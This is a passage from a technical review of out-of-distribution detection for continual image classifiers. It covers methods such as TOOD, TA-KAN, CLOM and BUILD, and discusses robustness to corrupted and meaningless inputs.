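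| ImageNet, 100 tasks | WA | 62.8% | 70.1% | 65.7% |

The largest gain is 8.1 points, for DER on CIFAR-10, but it only brings energy level with the uncorrected highest softmax probability. BiC benefits more clearly, because mean shift beats both uncorrected criteria on all three datasets. For iCaRL on CIFAR-100, the uncorrected highest softmax probability still scores about three points above the corrected energy.

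With WA on ImageNet, the correction lowered AUROC by 4.4 points. ElAraby and colleagues call the change marginal, but it is larger than most of the gains in the table. WA already aligns the weights of old and new classes, which would explain why the correction adds little. It is less clear why AUROC fell so much, and more runs are needed to tell whether the drop is real.

The results for iCaRL on CIFAR-10 are also puzzling. In the run that illustrates the confidence gap, TOOD recovered most of the 35 points lost on the first task, yet the average gain was only 0.6 points. The first task at the last stage makes up one twenty-fifth of this average (one of five tasks at one of five stages), so recovering 25 points there would alone add a full point. Either detection got worse for other tasks or stages, or the illustrated run was unusually favourable.

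Whether a learner needs the correction also depends on its network. The correction raised WA's AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 60.9% to 68.3% in a single run with a vision transformer, but lowered it from 71.9% to 71.7% with the usual ResNet.

ElAraby and colleagues compared TOOD and BER on iCaRL and BiC. TOOD takes less compute because it needs no further training. BER did much better with iCaRL on CIFAR-10, at 73.5% against TOOD's 66.5%. TOOD did better in the other three comparisons, but only slightly on CIFAR-100. The BER figures come from one run each. Combining the two methods was not consistently better than using one alone.

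No version of the correction undid manifold crowding. Applying the same centring to distances in feature space lowered AUROC by 0.76 points. When ElAraby and colleagues forced the classes to overlap in the synthetic experiment, detection fell to about 50% and TOOD recovered essentially none of the loss. Recentring can only use a difference that is still present in the logits, so once the features of known and OOD images coincide, the learner has to change its features to tell them apart.

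### Detection without stored images

TOOD needs images from every old task, but privacy rules or limited memory may make storing them impossible. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026) propose TA-KAN, a learner that stores none. It uses a frozen, pretrained image encoder. For each task, it learns prompts, which are small sets of extra vectors that adapt the encoder's output to that task. It also learns keys, which are vectors trained to resemble the features of the task's images.

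The final layer is a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN). An ordinary linear layer multiplies each feature by a weight. A KAN instead learns a curve for each feature, in this case by adding up bumps of the form

$$\phi(z) = \exp\left( -\frac{(z - c)^2}{2(\alpha_t s)^2} \right)$$

where $z$ is the value of the feature, $c$ is the centre of the bump, $s$ is the spacing between centres and $\alpha_t$ sets the width for task $t$. Training on a new task mainly changes the parts of each curve where that task's features fall, so it disturbs the old classes less.

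Udayangani and colleagues found that a standard KAN layer classified well but still separated old classes from OOD images much worse than recent ones. Their remedy is to give older tasks narrower bumps:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{\min} + \frac{t-1}{N-1}\,(1 - \alpha_{\min})$$

with $N$ the total number of tasks. For five tasks and $\alpha_{\min} = 0.5$, the widths are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. At a distance $s$ from its centre, a bump of width 1 still has a value of 0.61, while one of width 0.5 has dropped to 0.14. Narrow bumps therefore let the layer respond to the typical features of an old class without responding almost as strongly to nearby OOD images.

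For a new image, the learner finds the most similar key and uses the width of that key's task. It also uses this similarity to adjust the OOD score, which the paper calls guidance. It rescales the cosine similarity from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, then multiplies it by the highest softmax probability, so an image needs both a clear class and a matching task to count as familiar. With a probability of 0.9, an image whose similarity to the best key is 0.8 scores $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. If the similarity is 0.2, it scores $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$.

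The tests use the next task's classes as out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The table gives results on CUB-200, an image dataset of 200 bird species, averaged over splits into 5, 10 and 20 tasks.

| Final layer | False positives at 95% recall | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 68.7% | 78.8% | 68.0% |
| Standard KAN | 63.5% | 82.0% | 78.4% |
| Standard KAN with guidance | 58.5% | 82.8% | 78.4% |
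| KAN with narrow bumps for all tasks | 60.1% | 82.3% | 76.1% |
| TA-KAN | 58.0% | 83.9% | 78.0% |
| TA-KAN with guidance | 55.8% | 84.4% | 78.0% |

Adding guidance alone to the standard KAN gives most of the reduction in false positives, while varying the widths gives most of the gain in AUROC. Narrowing the bumps for every task lowers accuracy by more than two points, because the layer then copes less well with variation within a class. With ten tasks, an earlier criterion called MSP-BC-CE had a lower false positive rate than full TA-KAN, at 67.9% against 68.3%.

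The improvement was smaller on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions of objects. With 40 tasks, full TA-KAN had a higher AUROC than the standard KAN (86.4% compared with 84.6%) but lower accuracy (72.4% compared with 74.0%). Udayangani and colleagues suggest that narrow bumps work better for birds that differ in small details than for objects drawn in many styles.

The number of tasks makes strikingly little difference on ImageNet-R. Full TA-KAN had an AUROC of 85.9% with five tasks and 86.4% with 40. Even the linear layer declined only from 85.4% to 81.6%. This is probably due in large part to the frozen encoder, which keeps the old features from drifting. On CIFAR-100, several learners approached chance after 20 tasks, but the comparison is loose because the images and the choice of OOD classes differ. A pretrained encoder may also have seen objects much like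 the "unknown" ones, in which case the test is weaker evidence of how well the system detects inputs that are entirely new to it.

TA-KAN's schedule of widths also depends on the total number of tasks, which isn't known in advance when learning is open-ended. TA-KAN could use a different schedule, but it can't freely narrow an old task's bumps later, because the layer learned that task's weights for a particular width and the images needed to retrain them are gone.

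## How do the criteria cope with corrupted and meaningless inputs?

Most OOD images in the benchmarks on long task sequences show something recognisable. A deployed learner also receives blurred photographs, black frames from a covered camera and noise from a failing sensor. Some damaged images are still recognisable, so a detector shouldn't aim to flag them all.

### How a score should respond to damage

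Suppose a digit classifier is right on 90% of slightly blurred digits and 30% of badly blurred ones. If a criterion flags 60 of every 100 slightly blurred digits, it wrongly rejects at least 50, because the classifier would have misread only ten. If it also flags 60 of every 100 badly blurred digits, it leaves at least ten errors unflagged. A useful criterion would flag few slightly blurred digits and most badly blurred ones. The AUROC for telling damaged images from clean ones can't measure this, since detecting even the slightest blur raises the score.

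Researchers also disagree about whether such images are OOD. Tamang and colleagues count a changed image of a known class as OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) counts it as known because the classifier should be able to classify it, so its definition of known includes even a 3 that nobody can read.

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the standard corruption benchmark in 2019. Networks are trained on clean images and then tested on images altered by 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. According to Mundt and colleagues, none of the networks in the 2019 study was inherently robust, not even those that were more accurate on clean images.

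*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports a large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data, measuring accuracy and calibration. A calibrated classifier is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, so its confidence has to fall as damage lowers its accuracy. But calibration doesn't guarantee useful rejections. If the digit reader gave every badly blurred digit a confidence of 30% and got 30% of them right, it would be calibrated on those digits, but its confidence couldn't distinguish the correct answers from the wrong ones.

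*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applies the benchmark's corruptions to CIFAR-10 to check whether detectors that alter a network's internal activations harm its classification. On average, accuracy stayed the same as for the unmodified network. One version of the paper's own method raised accuracy a lot on some corruptions, such as changes in contrast, and lowered it on others. These results don't show whether the detection scores rise as the corruptions become more severe.

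### Noise adds reconstruction error and blur can remove it

Some kinds of damage can raise a criterion that other kinds lower. Reduced contrast and blur, for example, can lower reconstruction error. If an autoencoder can store only the average brightness of a row of four pixels, it rebuilds the row 0, 1, 0, 1 with every pixel at 0.5, for a total squared error of 1. Halving the contrast changes the row to 0.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0.75 and reduces the error to 0.25. Blurring the row until every pixel is 0.5 reduces the error to zero, although the pattern has disappeared.

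Noise, by contrast, raises reconstruction error. If each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image has independent noise of variance 0.01 added to it, and the autoencoder reproduces none of that noise, the squared error rises by about 31. Reconstruction error should therefore detect noisy photographs much better than blurred or foggy ones. Blurred digits may behave differently, because an autoencoder trained only on sharp strokes might redraw a blurred stroke sharply and get its grey edges wrong.

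The effect of corruption on entropy depends on what the damaged image comes to resemble. Blur removes details that separate the classes, which should make the classifier less certain and raise entropy. But it may also close the gaps in a 3 until it looks like an 8. The classifier can then be confident and wrong, and class distance can also fail because the image's features may lie close to those of real 8s.

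### Corrupted images offered to a learner that chooses its own data

Mundt and colleagues tested what happens when a learner uses its criterion to choose which images it trains on. They corrupted 7.5% of the images in CIFAR-10, using four kinds of noise, five kinds of blur, snow, fog, elastic distortion and changes to brightness, contrast and saturation. Each corruption had five levels of severity, and no image received more than one corruption. In some cases, people can hardly notice the two mildest levels.

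The corrupted 7.5% comes to 3,750 of the 50,000 training images. That was too few to affect a network trained on the whole dataset, but more than the learner would choose in total, so a bad selection rule could have picked only corrupted images.

The learner first trained on 100 random images. It then repeatedly chose 100 more from the pool, received their labels and continued training. Entropy, low confidence and reconstruction loss each selected the most extreme images, with the first two averaged over several dropout runs. K-means selected images that represented clusters in the pool. Latent EVT selected images spread evenly between outlier probabilities of 0.5 and 0.95, to avoid both familiar images and extreme outliers. The table shows classification accuracy averaged over five runs.

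| Selection rule | 900 images, clean pool | 900 images, corrupted pool | 2,900 images, clean pool | 2,900 images, corrupted pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.8% | 39.0% | 53.4% | 53.5% |
| Reconstruction loss | 41.1% | 38.3% | 55.2% | 50.9% |
| K-means | 38.3% | 36.1% | 50.5% | 47.6% |
| Entropy | 40.1% | 38.8% | 53.7% | 50.1% |
| Low confidence | 40.7% | 37.9% | 54.5% | 51.9% |
| Latent EVT | 44.7% | 43.8% | 57.4% | 56.8% |

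When the pool contained corrupted images, selecting by entropy, confidence or reconstruction loss did worse than choosing at random. Only about 7.5% of the images chosen at random are corrupted, and two fifths of those are mildly damaged. Corruption hurt selection by reconstruction loss most at 2,900 images, lowering it by 4.4 points, and its best run with corruption was worse than its worst run without. The evidence on entropy is less certain because its clean runs varied by about seven points and overlapped with the corrupted ones.

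Mundt and colleagues report the learner's accuracy but not how many corrupted images each rule selected, so the experiment gives no rejection rates. They say that classifier uncertainty and reconstruction loss pick very corrupted images "by definition". For reconstruction loss, this is plausible with noise but doubtful with blur, fog or low contrast, which may make an image easier to reconstruct. Separate results for each type of corruption would show whether the claim holds.

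The comparison also gives latent EVT an advantage, because only that rule had an upper limit. Selecting images with moderately high entropy would have avoided the most extreme images too. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for choosing images from the middle of the range than for preferring EVT to entropy. The pool also contained no unknown classes. An image of a new class might have an outlier probability above 0.95, and the rule would then discard it along with the badly corrupted images.

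A second experiment compared ways of choosing which images to keep for replay. Mundt and colleagues trained a model on the whole dataset, selected a small set of images and trained a new model on that set alone. With 600 images, corruption lowered accuracy from 39.5% to 35.7% for k-means on the latent codes, but only from 41.8% to 41.7% for latent EVT. Accuracy also fell only slightly, from 41.1% to 40.8%, for herding, which picks images whose average code matches that of the whole dataset.

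A method that always picks the image farthest from those already chosen scored 29.3% without corruption and 29.5% with it. This wasn't useful robustness, because the method already chose partly hidden cars and oddly lit aeroplanes from the clean dataset. With corruption, it chose noisy and blurred images instead.

### Noise and blank images in an autoencoder

Random pixels have no structure that a short code could store. If each value is uniformly random between 0 and 1 and the decoder returns mid-grey, the expected squared error for a colour image with 3,072 values is $3{,}072/12 = 256$. A plain mid-grey image has zero error with the same decoder. Reconstruction error should therefore flag noise easily and miss blank images.

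Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, found just this with models trained on CIFAR-10. *Likelihood Regret* (2020) tested further scores on a VAE. The table gives AUROC values from both papers. The papers used different constant images and models, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Study | Score | Constant images | Noise | House numbers |
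|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.6% | 100% | 17.5% |
| Yoon and colleagues | VAE, reconstruction error | 0.2% | 100% | 19.1% |
| Yoon and colleagues | VAE, likelihood | 0.2% | 100% | 18.5% |
| Yoon and colleagues | Normalised autoencoder | 96.3% | 100% | 92.0% |
| *Likelihood Regret* | VAE, likelihood | 25.8% | 100% | 19.3% |
| *Likelihood Regret* | VAE, complexity correction | 100% | 3.2% | 91.2% |
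| *Likelihood Regret* | VAE, latent Mahalanobis distance | 43.1% | 98.3% | 27.9% |
| *Likelihood Regret* | VAE, likelihood regret | 97.4% | 99.4% | 87.5% |

The ordinary autoencoder almost always ranks a blank image as more familiar than a real photograph. The digit reader could have the same problem, because an autoencoder that Yoon and colleagues trained on digits also reconstructed black images. But the problem depends on the training data. A VAE trained on clothing detected constant images by their likelihood with an AUROC of 92.8%.

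The complexity correction, which subtracts an image's compressed size from its negative log-likelihood, fixes the problem with blank images but can break the detection of noise. Noise barely compresses, so the correction subtracts a large amount. In this VAE, the average negative log-likelihood of noise was only 1.86 per dimension higher than that of photographs (compared with 5.33 in a Glow model), and the correction outweighed the difference.

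Neither study tests on its own the VAE's divergence from the prior. This divergence would miss a blank image if the encoder placed the image's code near the centre of the prior, and training on photographs does not prevent this.

Comparing batches is more likely to detect a failed camera than checking frames one at a time, because identical frames have no variation. Suppose a reference feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and every blank frame gives the value 0. No single frame looks unusual, but the squared Fréchet distance between the batch and the reference is $(0-0)^2 + (1-0)^2 = 1$.

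### Two ways to catch images that are too easy

The normalised autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues treats reconstruction error $\ell(x)$ as the energy of a probability distribution:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-\ell(x)/T}}{\Omega}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature and $\Omega$ makes the total probability one. Each training step lowers the error on real images and raises it on images sampled from the model. If the autoencoder rebuilds a blank image too well, that image has a high density, so it should appear among the samples, and training then raises its error.

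Finding such images is the hard part. The method starts with images that the decoder can produce and moves them step by step towards lower reconstruction error, adding some randomness. This search adds computation to training, and a continual learner would have to repeat it after every task. Yoon and colleagues also tuned the CIFAR-10 model using handwritten digits as examples of OOD data. The digit images are mostly black, so this may have helped with blank images.

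The method also improved the detection of new digits. When Yoon and colleagues left 1s out of the training data, an ordinary autoencoder detected them with an AUROC of only 13.1%, compared with 91.9% for the normalised one. A 1 has so few strokes that it is close to a blank image.

Likelihood regret leaves the VAE's training alone and asks how much better the model could explain one particular image. With the decoder fixed, it searches for the cloud of codes $\hat q$ that maximises the VAE's objective $\mathcal{L}$ for that image, and compares the result with the encoder's own cloud $q$:

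$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x; \hat q) - \mathcal{L}(x; q)$$

If the search raises the objective for a photograph from −3,000 to −2,990, the regret is 10. If it raises the objective for a blank image from −1,000 to −900, the regret is 100, so the blank image counts as more unusual despite its higher likelihood. The search takes less than 0.3 seconds per image. Regret works less well on photographs that resemble the known ones, with an AUROC of 71.4% for celebrity faces and 69.1% for LSUN photographs, again with CIFAR-10 as the known data.

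### Confidence and distance on synthetic images

We can't make a comparable prediction about entropy or class distance for meaningless images, because ordinary training doesn't determine how a classifier responds to them. *In or Out?* (2023) therefore proposes 17 simple tests for classifiers of ImageNet photographs, each with 400 synthetic images. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images at 95% recall. Judging each test separately makes sense because a detector could accept every black image and still have a good average.

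The table shows the percentage of images accepted. Two of the networks were also trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection. The cosine criterion uses only the angle between an image's features and those of each class. In "on–off noise", every colour value is randomly set to zero or its maximum.

| Network | Criterion | Black | White | Grey | Horizontal stripes | On–off noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
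| Vision transformer, extra training | Highest probability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Vision transformer, extra training | Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt | Highest probability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.5 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 100 |
| ConvNeXt | Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27.5 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, extra training | Highest probability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, extra training | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 42.5 |
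| ConvNeXt, extra training | Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the Mahalanobis distance accepts every blank image, possibly because these images lie closer to a class average than real ones do. Real images typically lie some way from the average, as samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian do. If this is the cause, also rejecting images that are too close to a class average would help.

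But the failure depends on the network. The ranking reverses on BiT, another convolutional network with extra training. Using the highest softmax probability, BiT accepts 48% of images of Gaussian noise and 81% of photographs with their pixels shuffled, but it accepts none of either using the Mahalanobis distance. Across 26 models, the Mahalanobis distance failed several tests on at least 21. A continual learner's network changes with every task, so a criterion that passes after the first task may fail after the fifth. The tests need no stored data and are easy to repeat.

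Nguyen and colleagues showed in 2015 that classifiers can confidently label synthetic patterns. The ConvNeXt results suggest that coloured stripes are sometimes enough to produce a confident label. Broad stripes are nearly as simple as a blank image, so a detector based on reconstruction error would probably miss many of them. People can also design inputs that fool a detector.

A detector can pass these tests and still fail to recognise new classes. The vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance passed all 17 but accepted 84% of doughnut photographs. Doughnuts are not an ImageNet class, and the model often confused them with bagels.

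### Changed images and new classes in one test

In "full-spectrum" detection, the detector has to separate both ordinary and changed images of known classes from images of new classes. For the digit reader, clean and blurred digits would count as known, and letters as OOD.

AUROC is an average over pairs, so its full-spectrum value is a weighted average. If a fraction $w$ of the known images are changed ones,

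$$A_{\text{full}} = (1-w)\,A_{\text{clean}} + w\,A_{\text{changed}}$$

Suppose a criterion separates letters from clean digits with an AUROC of 95% and from blurred digits with an AUROC of 65%. The full-spectrum AUROC, which covers clean and blurred digits together, is 80% if there are equal numbers of each. If only one digit in ten is blurred, it rises to 92%, although the criterion handles blur no better. A benchmark should therefore report the AUROCs for clean and blurred digits separately.

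This test can reveal when a detector's results depend on how the images look. *COOkeD* explains that "far" OOD datasets are easier to detect because they differ from the known data in appearance as well as in their classes. The earlier comparison of criteria on one encoder, which involved telling clothes from colour photographs, is an example. A detector that reacts mainly to colour or texture can do well there but reject a familiar object in an unfamiliar style.

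*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds a weakness in the usual full-spectrum design for ImageNet. The changed known images come from datasets of new photographs, artistic renditions and corrupted pictures, but the design doesn't control for differences in appearance between these images and the OOD images. The paper's replacement, ImageNet-FS-X, matches the appearance of the known and OOD images. In the digit reader's case, this would mean comparing blurred digits with blurred letters, so that blur alone can't show whether the class is known.

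*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that ASH, an older method that modifies activations, did best in full-spectrum tests on ImageNet and a 200-class version of it. The paper's own method performed about as well as the others.

Severe corruption is still a problem because full-spectrum scoring counts even an unreadable image as known, and so penalises a detector for correctly rejecting it. Grouping the corrupted images by severity and measuring the classifier's accuracy in each group would reveal this.

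### Adapting to a damaged stream that contains new classes

Some models continue training without labels after deployment to adapt to corrupted inputs. A common approach is to update the network so that its predictions on incoming images have lower entropy. This can help if the images are blurred but belong to known classes, since the most probable class is often the right one.

That assumption fails for new classes. Suppose the digit reader gives a blurred 3 a probability of 0.6 for "3" and a letter A a probability of 0.6 for "4", with the rest on one other digit in each case. Both predictions have an entropy of 0.67 nats, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag both images. If adaptation raises both probabilities to 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.33 nats and neither image is flagged. The higher confidence is justified for the blurred 3, but the A is now accepted as a 4. Lowering entropy on unknown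 inputs therefore removes the signal used to detect them.

Leaving flagged images out of the updates would protect the detector from the A, but it would also exclude the blurred 3, which is the kind of image the adaptation is for. The learner needs a second signal that distinguishes damage from novelty. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly argues that a detector should identify the kind of shift, because different kinds call for different responses, such as removing noise. LargeMonitor's inspection step does this for whole batches, separating corruption from new classes after an alarm.

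Another option is to use a frozen copy of the network for detection while a second copy adapts. The frozen copy's scores can't drift as the second copy becomes more confident, but it remains as sensitive to blur as it was before deployment, so it may keep rejecting digits that the adapted copy can now classify correctly.

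## What follows when the learner acts on a detection?

Detection errors do more harm when a continual learner uses its detections to choose training data, because each mistake can change how it treats later inputs. When every input belongs to a known class, detection can still help a learner work out which task an image came from or discard poor images it generated for replay.

### Training on flagged inputs

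In the earlier example, a digit reader receives 10,000 images, 100 of them letters, and wrongly flags 5% of the digits, or 495 images. Even if it catches 95 of the letters, a far higher rate than detectors achieved on long task sequences, only 95 of its 590 flags (16%) are correct.

If the learner treats everything it flagged as one new class, 84% of that class's training images will be digits it already knew. These will be the odd ones, such as badly written 7s or digits from old tasks whose scores have drifted. After training, the learner may confidently assign similar 7s to the new class, and a better threshold won't correct that.

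The same detector's flags are right much more often when unknown inputs are common. If half of the 10,000 images were letters, it would flag 4,750 letters and 250 digits, so 95% of its flags would be right. Tests that treat future classes as OOD resemble this case in their early stages.

If letters make up 1% of inputs and the catch rate stays the same, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1% for half the flags to be right, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten to be right. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 90 letters and 25 digits, so 78% of the remaining flags would be right. This assumes the two checks make independent mistakes, but both could easily flag a badly blurred digit.

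A person could sort the flagged images instead, but would have to label about six for every letter found. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open-World Continual Learning* that a system generally needs people anyway, because it can't name a new class or verify its own detections. They warn that any detection error will carry over into learning. In their experiments, they avoid this problem by supplying labelled data for every new task. They leave the harder case, in which users label only a few examples, to future work.

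### Choosing the task and then the class

The main result of Kim and colleagues is a theorem connecting task inference to OOD detection. It concerns images from tasks the learner already knows.

Let $X_k$ be the set of inputs that belong to task $k$, $X_{k,j}$ the part of it that belongs to class $j$, and $D$ the given information. Then

$$P(x \in X_{k,j} \mid D) = P(x \in X_{k,j} \mid x \in X_k, D)\; P(x \in X_k \mid D)$$

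The learner multiplies the probability of the class within its task by the probability of the task. Suppose the digit reader sees a 7, which belongs to the task containing 6 and 7. If it gives "7" a probability of 0.95 within that task and gives the task a probability of 0.70, the overall probability of "7" is $0.95 \times 0.70 = 0.665$. Raising the within-task probability to 1 would increase this only to 0.70, while raising the task probability to 0.95 would increase it to about 0.90.

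The theory assumes no overlap between tasks or between classes within a task. A class that returns in a later dataset satisfies this assumption if one counts the new examples as more data for the original task. A handwritten digit that could equally be a 3 or an 8 violates the assumption because it has no single correct class.

Kim and colleagues measure performance by cross-entropy, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner assigns to the correct answer. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so if the within-task loss is at most $\varepsilon$ and the task loss at most $\delta$, the class-incremental loss is at most $\varepsilon + \delta$. For the 7, the two losses are 0.05 and 0.36, which add up to 0.41.

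The next step replaces the task probabilities with one OOD detector per task. Detector $k$ gives a probability $P'_k$ that the image belongs to task $k$, and counts the other learned tasks as OOD. Dividing each $P'_k$ by the sum of them all gives task probabilities. If detector $k$ has a loss of at most $\delta_k$ and the correct task is $k_0$, then

$$H_{\text{CIL}}(x) \le \varepsilon + e^{\delta_{k_0}} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \left(1 - e^{-\delta_k}\right)$$

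where $H_{\text{CIL}}$ is the class-incremental loss and $T$ the number of tasks. As the detectors' losses approach zero, so does the second term. Good detection for each task and good prediction within tasks are therefore sufficient for good class-incremental learning.

Because of the sum over tasks, detectors that are good enough for a short sequence may be too weak for a long one. Suppose every detector gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95, so that each wrong task adds 0.05 to the sum. With five tasks, the correct task gets $0.95/(0.95 + 4 \times 0.05)$, or 83%. With twenty, it gets only 50%, because the small probabilities from the nineteen wrong tasks add up.

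A converse result also holds. If a class-incremental model has a loss of at most $\eta$ on an image, adding up the probabilities of each task's classes gives a detector for that task with a loss of at most $\eta$. Good detection is therefore necessary in the sense that a good detector must exist for each task, but the same model's energy score or reconstruction error could still be a poor detector. The theorems also apply only to a model after training, and don't cover how to train it without forgetting.

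### Inputs from outside every task

The guarantee covers only images from the learned tasks. A detector for the pair 0 and 1 could accept every image except those that look like a digit from 2 to 7. It would separate the learned tasks perfectly and still accept a letter A. If the other detectors worked the same way, they would all accept the A, and the theorem would still hold.

Kim and colleagues extend the theory by adding a pseudo-task for everything unknown. Its probability is

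$$P(\text{unknown}) = \frac{\prod_k (1 - P'_k)}{\sum_k P'_k + \prod_k (1 - P'_k)}$$

If five detectors each give a letter a probability of 5%, the unknown task gets 76%. With twenty such detectors, it gets 26%. The extended theorem assumes that every detector has a low loss on unknown inputs as well as on the other learned tasks. A learner needs this low loss in the open world, but the theorem can't guarantee it.

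One learner can be less accurate than another but better at detecting future classes. Kim and colleagues compared learners that all used the same pretrained network. HAT, which protects each task's parameters, averaged 62.7% accuracy over five experiments, against 66.9% for the replay method DER++, but its AUROC for detecting future classes was higher, at 80.5% against 78.1%.

### Protecting each task's detector with masks

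*Continual Learning Based on OOD Detection and Task Masking*, by Kim, Esmaeilpour and colleagues, describes CLOM, which builds a classifier for each task that also works as that task's OOD detector. CLOM runs the image through every task's classifier and picks the class with the highest output, whereas Expert Gate compared reconstruction errors.

To stop new tasks from damaging old detectors, CLOM uses the masks from HAT. For task $t$, each unit $i$ in layer $l$ has a learned number $e_{i,l}^t$, which a steep sigmoid $\sigma$ turns into a value close to 0 or 1:

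$$a_{i,l}^t = \sigma(s\, e_{i,l}^t)$$

The network multiplies the unit's output by this value, so a 0 switches the unit off for that task. When a later task arrives, training multiplies the update to the weight between units $i$ and $j$ by

$$1 - \min\left(a_{i,l}^{<t},\; a_{j,l-1}^{<t}\right)$$

where $a^{<t}$ is the largest mask value that any earlier task gave the unit. If earlier tasks use both units, the weight stays frozen. If they use only one, the weight can change freely, because the other unit is off whenever those tasks run. A penalty encourages tasks to share units, but the network may eventually run out of free ones and need to grow.

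CLOM trains its detector by rotating each training image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treating the results as extra classes, so a task with two classes trains on eight. The rotated images act as stand-ins for OOD data. At test time, CLOM averages the matching outputs for all four orientations, so ten tasks require 40 passes through the network.

On CIFAR-10 in five tasks, CLOM reached 87.8% without storing any old images, against 66.0% for DER++, which stores some. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks the figures were 63.3% and 55.3%. (*Open-World Continual Learning* reports these CLOM results again under the name HAT+CSI, so they are not independent confirmation.)

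The next table shows how results on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, changed with the task classifiers. SupSup, another learner that does not forget, selects a separate subnetwork of fixed weights for each task. AUROC measures how well each classifier separates its own task from the other learned tasks. All five versions use 20 stored images per class to put the outputs of different tasks on a common scale.

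| Learner | AUROC | Correct task | Correct class, task given | Correct class, no task given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupSup | 76.7% | 34.3% | 85.2% | 33.1% |
| SupSup with CLOM's classifiers | 84.9% | 63.7% | 90.0% | 62.1% |
| CLOM with ODIN as detector | 77.9% | 43.0% | 84.0% | 41.3% |
| CLOM without rotation classes | 82.6% | 59.5% | 89.8% | 57.5% |
| CLOM | 85.0% | 66.8% | 92.0% | 65.2% |

Most of CLOM's remaining errors come from choosing the wrong task. When it chooses the right task, it classifies the image correctly about 98% of the time. This is higher than its 92.0% accuracy when the task is given, probably because images that are hard to place in a task are also hard to classify within it. Multiplying the average accuracies therefore gives only a rough estimate of overall accuracy, although the product of probabilities is exact for each image.

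Better classifiers improved both steps, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of detection. But they improved the choice of task much more. Data augmentation alone doesn't seem to explain the results either. When Kim and colleagues gave the same augmentations to three replay learners, their average accuracy fell to between 18% and 37%. They suggest that the extra training data caused more forgetting, which the masks prevent.

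CLOM's detection gets much worse when its masks are weakened. With $s = 700$ on CIFAR-10, accuracy within old tasks dropped by an average of 0.1 points, AUROC was 92.2% and class-incremental accuracy was 88.0%. With $s = 1$, the sigmoid is not steep enough to protect the weights. The average drop within old tasks grew to 48.6 points, AUROC fell to 58.8% and class-incremental accuracy fell to 10.0%, which is chance for ten classes.

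Even with a high AUROC for each task, the learner can still choose the wrong task, because the classifiers train separately and their outputs may differ in size. A classifier whose outputs are all large can give the highest output for another task's images, even when every detector ranks images perfectly. CLOM corrects this by using stored images to fit a scale and a shift for each task. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, the correction raised accuracy from 63.3% to 64.9% with five stored images per class, and to 65.2% with twenty.

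LwF had the same problem in Kim and colleagues' experiments. On CIFAR-100, its average AUROC was higher than that of DER++ (88.3% against 86.0%), but its accuracy was much lower (45.3% against 53.7%) because it favoured recent tasks. Applying ODIN slightly lowered LwF's AUROC but raised its accuracy to 51.8%, apparently by reducing that bias.

### Detection without a buffer of old images

MORE combines masks with a pretrained network and trains on stored images of old tasks as examples of OOD data. In *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Gupta, Angioni and colleagues (2025) removed the stored images to test whether detection at test time could replace them. Their method, BUILD, keeps a pretrained vision transformer frozen and adds small trainable modules, called adapters, with masks that protect the parts earlier tasks use. Each task also gets its own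 output layer, or head, trained only on that task's data.

At test time, BUILD uses each task's head to score how familiar the image is, then assigns the image to the task with the highest score. Its best-performing scoring method combines energy with the Mahalanobis distance to the class averages. The learner saves those averages and the covariances when it learns each task.

These statistics would go out of date if the encoder changed, but fixed task parameters prevent this. If a task has its own unchanged path through the network, the same image gives the same feature vector as before, so the saved average still applies. However, BUILD also trains the transformer's normalisation layers, so its statistics stay exact only if each task keeps its own copy of those layers.

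The table compares BUILD with MORE on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. MORE normally updates its old heads with images from later tasks, and the middle row shows MORE without that step. The first three result columns use the kind of score that worked best for each method, which was softmax probability with the Mahalanobis distance for MORE and energy with the same distance for BUILD.

| Learner | Final accuracy | Future-class AUROC | Forgetting | Final accuracy, energy alone |
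|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORE | 70.4% | 81.1% | 22.4 points | 4.7% |
| MORE without updates to old heads | 71.7% | 80.7% | 3.1 points | 38.3% |
| BUILD | 73.5% | 81.0% | 8.6 points | 69.4% |

BUILD matched MORE without storing images and trained in less than half the time. With twenty tasks, it scored slightly lower, at 69.0% accuracy and 78.4% AUROC against MORE's 69.9% and 80.0%. Gupta and colleagues list as a limitation that BUILD forgets more than the version of MORE in the middle row. Some forgetting is possible even when no old parameter changes, because each new head can outscore the correct one on images of the old classes.

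The collapse of MORE under energy alone is probably another problem of scale, since its training doesn't make logit sizes comparable between heads. BUILD seems less sensitive to the choice of score, although its accuracy also varied by about ten points across the four scores tested with the basic detector.

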